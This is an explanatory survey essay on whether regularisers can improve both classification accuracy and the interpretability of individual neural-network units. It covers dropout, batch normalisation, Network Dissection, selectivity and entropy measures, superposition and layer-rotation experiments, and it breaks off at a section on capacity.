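# Regularisers that improve both classification performance and the interpretability of individual units in neural networks

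## What would such a regulariser have to do?

A regulariser is anything added to a neural network's training to make the network more accurate on data it wasn't trained on. Dropout and batch normalisation are two of the best known. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) reported that both made the individual units of an image classifier harder to interpret, and left open whether any regulariser could improve accuracy and interpretability together. Researchers have since tried extra terms in the training objective, extra labels and sparser networks. To judge those attempts, we need to define some terms and decide what counts as success.

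### Units, losses and penalties

A unit is the smallest part of a network that people usually try to interpret. In a fully connected layer, a unit is one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional layer, the same small set of weights slides over the whole image and produces a grid of values, one per location, called a feature map or channel. The whole map counts as one unit because all its values come from the same weights and so respond to the same pattern. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used in much of the early work, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, conv5. A unit is interpretable if its activity matches one concept that a person can name, such as beds or waterfalls, according to a stated measure.

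Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a classifier, this is usually the cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to every class, and the loss on one image is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, averages the loss over a small batch of images at a time and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

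A low training loss does not guarantee good results on new images. With enough units, many different settings of the weights fit the training set almost perfectly. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) explain in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* that almost all of these settings do worse on new data, because training has tuned the units to work well together on the training examples. Researchers detect this problem, called overfitting, by keeping some labelled images out of training and measuring held-out accuracy, the share of those images that the network classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues used 200 held-out images for each class of Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and their AlexNet classified about half of them correctly.

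One way to regularise is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λR

Here R is a number computed from the network, larger when the network has more of some unwanted property, and λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 0, the network trains on cross-entropy alone. Raising λ pushes training towards a smaller R, even if cross-entropy ends up higher. The classic choices of R are the sum of the squared weights (L2) and the sum of their absolute values (L1), both meant to reduce overfitting. But R can measure any property with a usable gradient, including one that researchers hope will make units easier to interpret. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) proposes an R that penalises units whose activity changes a lot when the input is randomly perturbed within a small radius. The method starts from a network that already classifies well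 and continues training at a low learning rate, so that the penalty can take effect without ruining classification performance.

The formula does not guarantee that one R will improve both classification and interpretability. Choosing λ on the same images that supply the final score makes the reported accuracy a little too high. Hinton and colleagues chose their network designs on a separate validation set before using the test set, and λ should be chosen the same way.

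### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout regularises without a penalty term R, by setting a random selection of units to zero on every training example, so that the example passes through a thinned version of the network. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, write this as ỹ = r ∗ y, where y is the list of a layer's outputs and r is a list of random ones and zeros, each equal to one with probability p. For hidden units p = 0.5 is common. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and training samples a new one for each example. At test time the procedure keeps every unit and multiplies the outgoing weights by p, so that the next layer receives the same input on average as in training. (Dividing by p during training has the same effect; *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) calls this "inverted dropout".) The rationale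 is that a unit useful only alongside several specific others loses its value when half of them are missing, so training favours units that help in many contexts. The gains were large for their time. On a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best comparable network made 160 errors; Hinton and colleagues got about 130 with dropout and a limit on the size of each unit's weights, and about 110 when they also dropped some input pixels. In convolutional layers, dropout can set whole feature maps to zero, which is called channel dropout.

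*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced batch normalisation to speed up training. The method takes each unit's value x before the nonlinearity, subtracts the unit's mean μ over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation: x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The unit then passes on y = γx̂ + β, where γ and β are a scale and a shift learned for that unit. With the right values, γ and β can undo the standardisation, so the layer can still represent whatever it could before. In a convolutional layer, μ and σ are computed over all locations in the feature map and all images in the batch, and the map has a single γ and a single β. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, and the operation becomes one linear rescaling per unit. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, a network with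 batch normalisation and a retuned training schedule reached the original network's 72.2 per cent accuracy in one-fourteenth of the steps. Batch normalisation also has a regularising effect as a by-product, because an image's values during training depend on which other images share its batch, and this acts as noise. Ioffe and Szegedy found that they could weaken or remove dropout, and that shuffling the batches more thoroughly added about 1 per cent to validation accuracy, as one would expect if the noise helps.

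### The open problem

Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba trained an AlexNet on scenes, along with one variant that added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers and another that added channel dropout to conv5. Single units carried less class-specific information in both variants than in the plain network. The researchers end their experiments by observing that nobody yet had a regulariser that "improves both the classification performance and interpretability of individual units". Batch normalisation left accuracy about the same in this experiment and channel dropout lowered it by 2 per cent, so the evidence that these methods help accuracy comes from their use elsewhere.

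An overlapping group had made a related request a year earlier. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for matching units to labelled visual concepts. They found far fewer matches under batch normalisation and asked for ways to keep its benefits "without destroying interpretability". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of that work, repeats the request word for word.

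The 2017 request is for a regulariser that preserves the benefits of batch normalisation, mainly faster training. When Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation to their ImageNet network and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 72.7 per cent, and the network matched the original's accuracy in less than half as many steps. A substitute with equal accuracy and interpretable units that took several times as long to train would not meet the 2017 request. It might meet the 2018 one if it also beat the plain network on accuracy.

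Researchers had pursued both goals before anyone called the problem open. *Learning Less-Overlapping Representations* (2017) presents a regulariser for neural networks and sparse coding, and claims that it reduces overfitting and improves interpretability. However, "interpretability" can mean many things, and the 2018 problem is specifically about what individual units respond to.

### Three goals that often run together

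Papers in this area tend to describe their results as improving interpretability "while maintaining performance", or use similar wording. This can refer to three different outcomes.

A *joint gain* means higher held-out accuracy and clearer units from the same change. Only a joint gain solves the 2018 problem as stated. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) claims that a regulariser rewarding a layer for covering more diverse concepts raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network by one percentage point on a subset of Places365 and increased the number of interpretable units. Such a claim needs a strong baseline, because almost any regulariser will improve an under-regularised network.

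One goal for such a regulariser is to make units clearer while keeping accuracy the same. *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization* (Tong, van Dijk and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty that arranges a layer's units on a graph and pushes neighbouring units towards similar activity, "without significantly impacting performance". That wording allows for a small loss, which is hard to detect. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, a test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a small evaluation can easily miss a real loss of that size. Accuracy also varies when the same network is retrained from a different random start, and comparing one run with the penalty to one without cannot separate this variation from the penalty's effect.

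A regulariser could give up a small, measured amount of accuracy for clearer units. Bau and colleagues showed such a trade-off without a regulariser when they removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy fell by 0.5 per cent, and the layer matched many more distinct concepts. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of concepts further. For a penalty, the natural evidence is accuracy and unit clarity at several values of λ, rather than one, so that readers can see how much accuracy is lost for each extra interpretable unit.

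Which goal a method meets can depend on the baseline. Suppose a new method matches the accuracy of a batch-normalised network and the interpretability of a plain one. It is then more interpretable than the batch-normalised network at the same accuracy, and more accurate than the plain network with equally interpretable units. Neither comparison shows a gain in both, but reporting the accuracy gain from one and the interpretability gain from the other could make it look as if there were a joint gain.

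### Why anyone wants readable units, and the case against

Readable units help to explain particular mistakes. In the longer Network Dissection paper, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier of human actions on a network's last convolutional layer. The score for each action is a weighted sum of unit activities, so one can rank the units by how much each contributed and look up the concept each one matches. The classifier labelled one picture of gardening as cutting vegetables, and the ranking traced the mistake to a unit that detects tables, which had responded to the ground.

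Interpretable units also let people check what a network's decision is based on. Unit 115 in the conv5 layer of the 2018 AlexNet responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues ablated it by setting its output to zero, accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. So the label "bed" predicted which classes would lose accuracy, and the network was using the unit to recognise them.

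Zhou's group ran that experiment in response to Ari Morcos and colleagues, who had found that ablating units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks through such units "may be misleading". Zhou's group confirmed the finding but thought overall accuracy was the wrong measure, since a 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by about 0.06 points. I find their reply convincing evidence that some single units matter to some classes, but it does not show that single units are the best thing to interpret.

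The deeper objection concerns how networks store information. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation for polysemantic units. In this account, a network represents each feature of the input as a direction in the space of a layer's activities, where each unit is an axis. A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. The network can use these overlapping directions to store more features than the layer has units, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because each active feature also produces a weak signal for others. If most features are absent most of the time, interference is rare and the benefit of storing more features outweighs it.

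"Toy Models of Superposition" showed this in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

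Superposition forces some units to be polysemantic, because if n units respond to many more than n features, the average unit must respond to more than one (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). But a layer with no more features than units could still have polysemantic units if the feature directions lie at an angle to the axes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which it treats as one possible cause.

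What a regulariser can achieve depends on the cause. If the features are only at an angle to the axes, a penalty that aligns them could in principle leave accuracy unchanged, and a gain in both accuracy and interpretability is at least conceivable. If the layer holds more features than it has units, giving each unit one concept means discarding features or adding units, and the best available result may be clearer units with a known loss of accuracy or a larger layer.

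Partly for this reason, much of the field has stopped reading units directly. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, describes a shift towards training a second model on the first model's activities and reading the second model instead. For example, a sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Wilam does not say which approach is better, but notes that reading units directly requires no second model, and that the named units belong to the network itself, so researchers can remove them and observe the effect. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) adds that the alternatives require a lot of computation, and still calls it a fundamental question whether single neurons correspond to single concepts.

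Work on making individual units clearer also continues in language models, where performance is measured by prediction loss rather than classification accuracy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network that allows only a fixed number of units to be active at once. A second language model wrote a description of each of 100 sampled units, then used it to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the unit. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, a 43 per cent relative improvement over an ordinary network with the same prediction loss. This implies a score of about 61 per cent for the ordinary network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

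## How is the interpretability of one unit measured?

Researchers call a unit interpretable when it passes a test, but they use different tests, and a regulariser can raise the score on one without changing the score on another. For image classifiers, much of the evidence comes from Network Dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is active with the parts that people have marked as showing a concept. Other measures use class labels, a second neural network, or the spread of a unit's activity over categories.

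### Network Dissection

The method needs images labelled with concepts. Bau and colleagues built such a collection, Broden, by merging five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels outline a concept pixel by pixel, while texture and scene labels cover the full image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled black, cat and leg.

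The network processes every Broden image without further training. For each unit, the method collects the values at all locations in all images and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. Because each unit has its own threshold, units with large outputs get no advantage. A feature map has far fewer locations than the image has pixels, so the method enlarges the map to the image's size, filling the gaps by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union:

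IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the label) / (pixels in the mask, the label or both)

The intersection and union counts cover every image in the dataset except those with no label of the concept's type. Their ratio, the IoU, is 0 if the mask and label never overlap and 1 if they coincide. A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, it is matched only to the one with the highest IoU. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts its units match.

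Suppose a mask has 100 pixels, a label has 50, and they share 6. Together they cover 100 + 50 − 6 = 144 pixels, so the IoU is 6/144 = 0.042 and the unit passes, even though 94 of the mask's 100 pixels lie outside the concept and the mask misses 44 of the 50 labelled pixels. If they shared only 5 pixels, the IoU would be 5/145 = 0.034 and the unit would fail.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, though well above chance. If a mask and a label each covered 0.5 per cent of all pixels and were placed independently, their IoU would be about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. The fixed size of the mask limits the score for common concepts. A unit active only on a colour that fills 10 per cent of all pixels can reach at most about 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, and no unit can pass for a colour that fills more than 12.5 per cent. A low IoU can therefore mean either a poor match or a very common concept. Zhou and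 colleagues found much higher scores in two deeper networks, ResNet and DenseNet, where bus and aeroplane detectors had an IoU above 0.25.

Bau's group reply to the worry about leniency that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network, but the ranking of the networks stays stable. This is a good defence of the rankings, but it does not show that a unit with an IoU of 0.042 detects what its label names. The ranking could also depend on the cut-off if a future penalty moved many units from 0.035 to 0.045. Reporting the count at several cut-offs would address this with little extra work.

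Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and answered whether a phrase described most of them. At conv5 they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels written by other people. Both figures cover only the 194 of 256 units that raters had already found interpretable, so the accepted automatic labels cover about 138 units, or 54 per cent of the layer. In the longer paper's breakdown by type of concept, raters accepted 75 per cent of the automatic object labels at conv5 but only 39 per cent of the texture labels. They accepted 96 per cent of the human descriptions of the same texture units. An increase in texture detectors is therefore weaker evidence that a regulariser makes units interpretable than an increase in object detectors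 is.

The score also depends on the vocabulary of labelled concepts. A unit that responds perfectly to something absent from Broden either isn't counted as a detector or gets the nearest available label. For one AlexNet unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". The number of units in the layer also affects the score. ResNet had the most unique detectors of the five architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared, but VGG had the most per unit, so a fair test of a regulariser keeps the number of units fixed. Finally, the score depends on the basis used to represent the layer's activations, since rotating the axes can remove most detectors without changing what the layer can classify.

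### Class selectivity

The class selectivity index needs no concept labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged a unit's activity over the test images of that class, first averaging over all locations if the unit was a feature map. The index compares the highest class average, μ_max, with the mean for all other classes, μ_other:

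selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

For a unit with mean activity 3 for one class and 1 for the rest, this gives (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for a unit equally active for every class to 1 for a unit active for only one class. This range holds when activity is never negative, as it is after the usual nonlinearity.

With many classes, the selectivity index hardly distinguishes a unit that responds to one class from a unit that responds to several. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, and one of its units has a mean activity of 3 for two classes and 0 for the other 998. The mean outside the top class is 3/999, or about 0.003, so the selectivity is 0.998. If the unit responded equally to ten classes and not to the rest, its selectivity would still be 0.98. On a dataset with ten classes, a unit that responds equally to two of them and not to the rest scores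 0.8. So a unit that responds to two unrelated classes can look almost perfectly selective, and scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are hard to compare.

Morcos and colleagues point out another limitation, that the index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. It can be high for a unit that is informative about many classes. They left open whether their results apply to units selective for features instead of classes. Like the other unit-level measures, the index misses selectivity found only in combinations of units.

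A unit can score high on class selectivity and low on concept alignment, or the reverse. For example, a unit might respond to the folds of a duvet, the edge of a headboard and the glow of a bedside lamp. Its selectivity would be high because it would be far more active for bedrooms than for other scenes, but its mask would be scattered over parts of several objects and might match no Broden label. A unit that responds only to sky could match the label "sky" well, but its selectivity would be low because its average activity would be similar for beaches, airfields, harbours and wheat fields. A regulariser that raises selectivity might therefore replace sky units with bedroom units, leaving fewer units that a person could name.

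### CLIP-Dissect

Marking concepts pixel by pixel is expensive. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids it by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The method takes any set of images and a list of candidate words. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, describe the steps. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. The network under study then processes the same images, and the method records each unit's activity. Each unit gets the word c with the highest value of a similarity called soft WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information):

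similarity = log E[p(c | B)] − λ log p(c)

B is the set of images that activate the unit most. The first term is high when the word fits those images. The second term favours words that fit few images in general, so that a word suited to almost any picture is not chosen every time. Here λ sets the strength of that correction and is unrelated to a penalty weight. "Soft" means that images belong to B by degree, and images that activate the unit more strongly count for more.

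The method labelled all the units in five layers of a 50-layer network in four minutes. It named output units correctly 95 per cent of the time, but this was an easy test because each output unit stands for one class and the correct class name was among the candidates. For units in general, Dorszewski and colleagues cite a user study in which about 55 to 80 per cent of the descriptions fitted. In the same study, 20 to 30 per cent of the units had no simple description.

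*CLIP-Dissect* suggests treating a unit as interpretable if its similarity exceeds 0.16. Because the score depends on the images and words used, Dorszewski and colleagues instead took each layer's mean similarity as the cut-off. This suited their comparison of the kinds of concept in different layers, but it would be a poor way to test a regulariser, because if every unit became clearer, the mean would rise too and roughly the same number of units might pass. *CoSy* (2024) also objects that the descriptions come from CLIP, which is itself hard to interpret.

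### Scores from language models

For units in language models, researchers often use a second language model as an interpreter. The interpreter describes a unit from passages that strongly activate it, then predicts the unit's activity on new passages. The automated interpretation score is the agreement between predicted and real activity, measured either as a correlation or as the share of correct predictions (as in *Sparse Transformer*).

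A low score can mean that the unit is unclear, or that the interpreter described it badly. A convincing description can also be wrong. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examined a sparse autoencoder feature with the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, far too many for such a narrow category. A test that uses only strongly activating passages could miss this, so the new passages should include randomly chosen text.

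Researchers can avoid the interpreter if they have text with labelled features. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) gives the example of European Parliament documents with more than 28,000 instances of nine features. Researchers can treat a unit's activity as a prediction that a feature is present and score it with F1, which combines the share of the unit's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's instances that the unit activates on. Such tests are slow and can find only labelled features.

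### Entropy and other measures of monosemanticity

Entropy-based measures ask how widely a unit's activity is spread over a set of categories, which can be classes, concepts or words. Divide the unit's activity for each category by the total over all categories, so that the shares p add up to 1. The entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is 0 if all of a unit's activity belongs to one category, 0.69 if it is split equally between two, and ln C if it is spread equally over C categories. Lower entropy means a more monosemantic unit. Unlike class selectivity, entropy clearly distinguishes a unit that responds to one category from a unit that responds to two, even when there are 1,000 categories.

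*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies this to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Its token entropy adds up a unit's activity on each token and divides by the length of the whole text, so a common token carries more weight than a rare one that activates the unit equally. The measure does not take meaning into account, so a unit that responds equally to "glad", "happy", "merry" and "joyful" has the same entropy as one that responds equally to "glad", "copper", "Tuesday" and "if", if the tokens are equally common.

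Takahashi and colleagues add semantic entropy to take meaning into account. They select the tokens that activate a unit strongly, compute how similar the model's representations of each pair are, sort the pairs into bins by similarity and take the entropy of the bins. They interpret a low value as a sign that the tokens are related. But the entropy is low whenever most of the pairs fall into one bin, even if the pairs in that bin have almost nothing in common, so they would also have to report the average similarity.

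Some measures work only if the features are known in advance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a unit's largest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and calls the unit monosemantic if the ratio exceeds 0.999. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses inputs that fall into known clusters and computes the share of a unit's total activation energy that comes from inputs in its own cluster.

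*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that needs no labels. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly each image activates the unit, and it ranges from −1 to 1. A high score means that the images that most activate the unit resemble each other, but it doesn't identify the concept they share. A unit that mixes distinct concepts is also hard to recognise from its score. If a unit responds equally to dogs and to bridges, only about half the pairs are alike, so it can score the same as a unit with one broad concept.

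### Recent criticism of the measures

Recent work has questioned whether a unit would keep its label if the images changed. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 new image sets from an original set, with replacement, and used each one to label units of a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. Network Dissection's labels varied less than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The researchers suggest that Network Dissection is steadier because it uses information about where in an image a unit is active. Oikarinen and Weng developed CLIP-Dissect, which makes the unfavourable comparison more credible.

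They also derive a bound on how far a measured score can be from its true value. In their analysis a unit is either on or off for each image, and the error in IoU is at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability 1 − δ. Here n is the number of images where the unit is on, the concept is present, or both. Guaranteeing an error below 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 4,600 such images. This is a worst-case bound, and Network Dissection counts pixels instead of whole images, so typical errors may be much smaller. But 0.02 is half of the cut-off, and Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images, so labels for rare concepts deserve particular caution.

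As a remedy, Yan and colleagues report a set of candidate labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Their guarantee that the set contains the right concept holds only if that concept is on the concept list and matches the unit clearly better than the others. If the right concept is missing from that list, resampling can return the same wrong label every time.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) criticise the reliance on strong activations. A unit can encode the absence of a concept, so that its activity falls when the concept appears. The images that activate such a unit most do not contain the concept, so a method that uses only those images cannot identify the concept. To test for this, the researchers took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a network's final layer before the classifier, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each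 image. In the VGG19 network, average activity was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the unit least. In a 50-layer ResNet, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

The experiment is good evidence that many units are suppressed by certain patterns. The evidence that people can name those patterns is limited to a few examples, such as a unit that responds to Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Labelling that unit "Border Collie" would be correct but incomplete. Researchers can find the missing part by examining the inputs that most lower the unit's activity, measured before the nonlinearity turns negative values into zeros.

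A third criticism applies to language models, where a unit active for both a financial bank and a river bank looks polysemantic. Standard measures treat this as a sign of superposition, but the unit may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this on 407 words with several meanings in nine models, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared how much a model's unit activity overlapped for the same word with different meanings, and for different words with the same meaning. The same word produced more overlap in every model. They express the gap as

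R_lex = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

where each term is an average overlap. A value above 0 means that sharing a word contributes more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, an early language model, it fell from 0.74 in the first layers to 0.29 in the last.

It is less clear how much this distorts existing results. Correcting for it reclassified about 10 per cent of the GPT-2 units that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa consider their correction conservative, because it covers only the 50 units most strongly tied to each word. Different measures can also give opposite results for the same unit. A unit that responds to every use of "bank" and to nothing else has a token entropy of 0, which suggests perfect monosemanticity, but it would count as polysemantic under a measure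 based on meanings. Anyone who claims that a language model has clearer units therefore has to state whether a concept is a word or a meaning.

### How a penalty can raise a score without making units clearer

A penalty can be built from the same measure that is later used to evaluate it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) includes the average class selectivity index in the training loss, with weight α. A positive α raises selectivity and a negative α lowers it. This is a sensible way to study what selectivity does, but a higher index after training is not independent evidence that the units are easier to interpret. Suppose the unit from the earlier example has activity 3 on every image of one class and 1 on every other image. If the constant added to its input falls by 1, these values become 2 and 0. Selectivity rises from 0.5 to 1, although the unit responds to the same pattern as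 before, and the next layer can compensate by adjusting its own constants.

CLIP-based scores can be circular in the same way. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduces a similarity function, "cos cubed", that works almost as well as soft WPMI for naming output units and has a usable gradient. A network trained to increase it will probably also score well on CLIP-Dissect, even if CLIP misjudges the images. A measure with a different source of judgement can check for this, such as ratings from people who see held-out images without knowing which network is being rated. In the selectivity example, Network Dissection would expose the problem, because it uses a unit's most active locations and the shift does not change which locations those are.

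A score can also rise because many units come to match one concept. If a penalty turns 30 unlabelled units into sky detectors, the share of interpretable units goes up, but the layer covers at most one more concept. Duplicates also occur without such a penalty; Dorszewski and colleagues found 19 units labelled "green" in the first layer of one image model. Reporting the number of unique detectors alongside the total, for layers of equal width, shows how much duplication there is. With a list of 20,000 English words, as in CLIP-Dissect, researchers should also merge near-synonyms before counting, or "dog" and "puppy" will count as two concepts.

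Dead units, which are never active, can make an average score misleadingly high or low. Suppose a layer has five units with a selectivity of 0.8 and five with 0.2, for a mean of 0.5. If a penalty switches off the five less selective units, the mean over the active ones rises to 0.8, though no unit has become more selective. Morcos and colleagues gave dead feature maps a score of 0, which would lower the mean to 0.4. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* averages only over specialised units, chosen from those that together account for 99.9 per cent of the total importance for the output, so its average alone does not show how many units dropped out. Nearly dead units are harder to spot, because a unit active on a single test image gets perfect scores, with a selectivity of 1 and a class entropy of 0. Researchers can check for these problems by reporting how many units are active on a reasonable number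 of held-out images, and by giving the score for all units as well as for the active ones.

A narrow concept list can make units look clearer than they are. A method that always picks the best available word labels every unit, so a dog unit scored against a list of colours may be labelled "brown". A penalty that uses the list during training can also push units towards the listed concepts at the expense of equally clear units for other things. The score then rises even if the total number of nameable units falls. Researchers could detect this by rescoring the networks with and without the penalty on a larger list, including concepts that the penalty never used, or by asking people to describe the units without a list.

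## Must an accurate network have unreadable units?

Two networks can classify every image identically even if only one has readable units. Zhou and colleagues showed this by rotating a layer, which replaces each unit with a fixed mix of the original units. They were testing a claim by Szegedy and colleagues in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that single high-level units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. If that were true, a rotation would change which concepts the units match, but not how many.

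### Rotating a layer

The experiment used the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. A rotation is a 256 × 256 matrix Q that preserves all lengths and angles. Multiplying the layer's output f(x) by a random Q gives 256 new values at each location, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The fully rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. The number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou's group then repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. Both networks lost many detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

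The rotation destroys no information, because the inverse matrix Qᵀ restores every original value. If g is the rest of the network and r = Qf(x) is the rotated layer, then g(Qᵀr) is exactly the original output. The researchers also tested whether the later layers could learn to use the rotated values without being given the inverse. They froze the lower layers of a Places365 AlexNet, then reset and retrained the three fully connected layers above them. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent before retraining, 51.9 per cent after retraining on the unrotated layer, and 51.7 per cent after retraining on the rotated one.

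A layer with two units is enough to see why. Let a be the activity of a dog unit and b the activity of a car unit, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b)/√2  v = (b − a)/√2

An image of a dog (a = 1, b = 0) gives u = 0.71 and v = −0.71. An image of a car (a = 0, b = 1) gives 0.71 for both. Unit u is polysemantic because it responds equally to dogs and cars, while v is positive for cars and negative for dogs. If the next layer computes a dog score of 2a − b, it can compute the same score from the rotated units as 0.71u − 2.12v, which is still 2 for the dog and −1 for the car. The class probabilities and the cross-entropy are therefore unchanged. An L2 penalty on these weights is also the same for both versions, since 2² + 1² and 0.71² + 2.12² both equal 5. With 256 units the mixing is much worse, because each new unit typically gives each old one a weight of about 1/16, so no single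 concept dominates.

So the classification loss does not rule out readable units, but it does not favour them either. Zhou and colleagues write that interpretability is "neither a prerequisite nor an obstacle to discriminative power". A regulariser could therefore, in principle, steer training towards the more readable of several equally accurate networks. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that batch normalisation makes units less readable by letting the axes rotate more easily during training.

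However, the experiment started with readable units and made them unreadable, so it does not show that every accurate network with unreadable units is a rotated version of a readable one. If the layer holds more concepts than it has units, no rotation will give each concept its own unit.

### Why the network's own axes still matter

Human raters could interpret most of the units in an AlexNet's conv5, which would be very unlikely if every set of axes were equally good for the network. The likely explanation is the nonlinearity, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero in each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture distinguishes them from other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent words,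 have no privileged basis, because multiplying them by any invertible matrix doesn't change the model's output if the next weights include the inverse.

Zhou's group applied their rotation after the nonlinearity. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it could undo the rotation. A rotation before the nonlinearity can lose information permanently. With the dog and car units, a strong dog response (a = 2, b = 0) becomes u = 1.41, v = −1.41, and the ReLU turns this into (1.41, 0). A dog next to a car (a = 1, b = 1) becomes u = 1.41, v = 0, which the ReLU leaves as (1.41, 0). Both images now give the same values, so no later layer can distinguish them. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left them as (2, 0) and (1, 1).

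Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then repeated the process for each later layer in turn. Retraining did not restore the original accuracy. The error grew with depth, and was similar to that of a network whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer also raised the error significantly, and the increase was again larger for later layers.

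A trained network therefore depends on its own axes, but there isn't one correct set of them. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and paired up their units to maximise the total correlation. The match hardly improved when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Giving both networks the same frozen early layers did help, and two shared blocks were enough to raise the match significantly.

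The experiment by Brown's group shows that the directions of the axes matter to the computation. It doesn't show whether each axis corresponds to something a person can name, because the group did not label any units. Elhage's group likewise treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition, with no guarantee that features will align with it. Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet three times from different random starts and found similar numbers of unique detectors each time. This is a little evidence that networks can learn different units and still be about equally readable.

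### When features outnumber units

The best argument for a real conflict between accuracy and readable units is about capacity. A layer with fewer units than useful features may perform better with superposition than with one feature per unit. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues can be used to calculate when it does.

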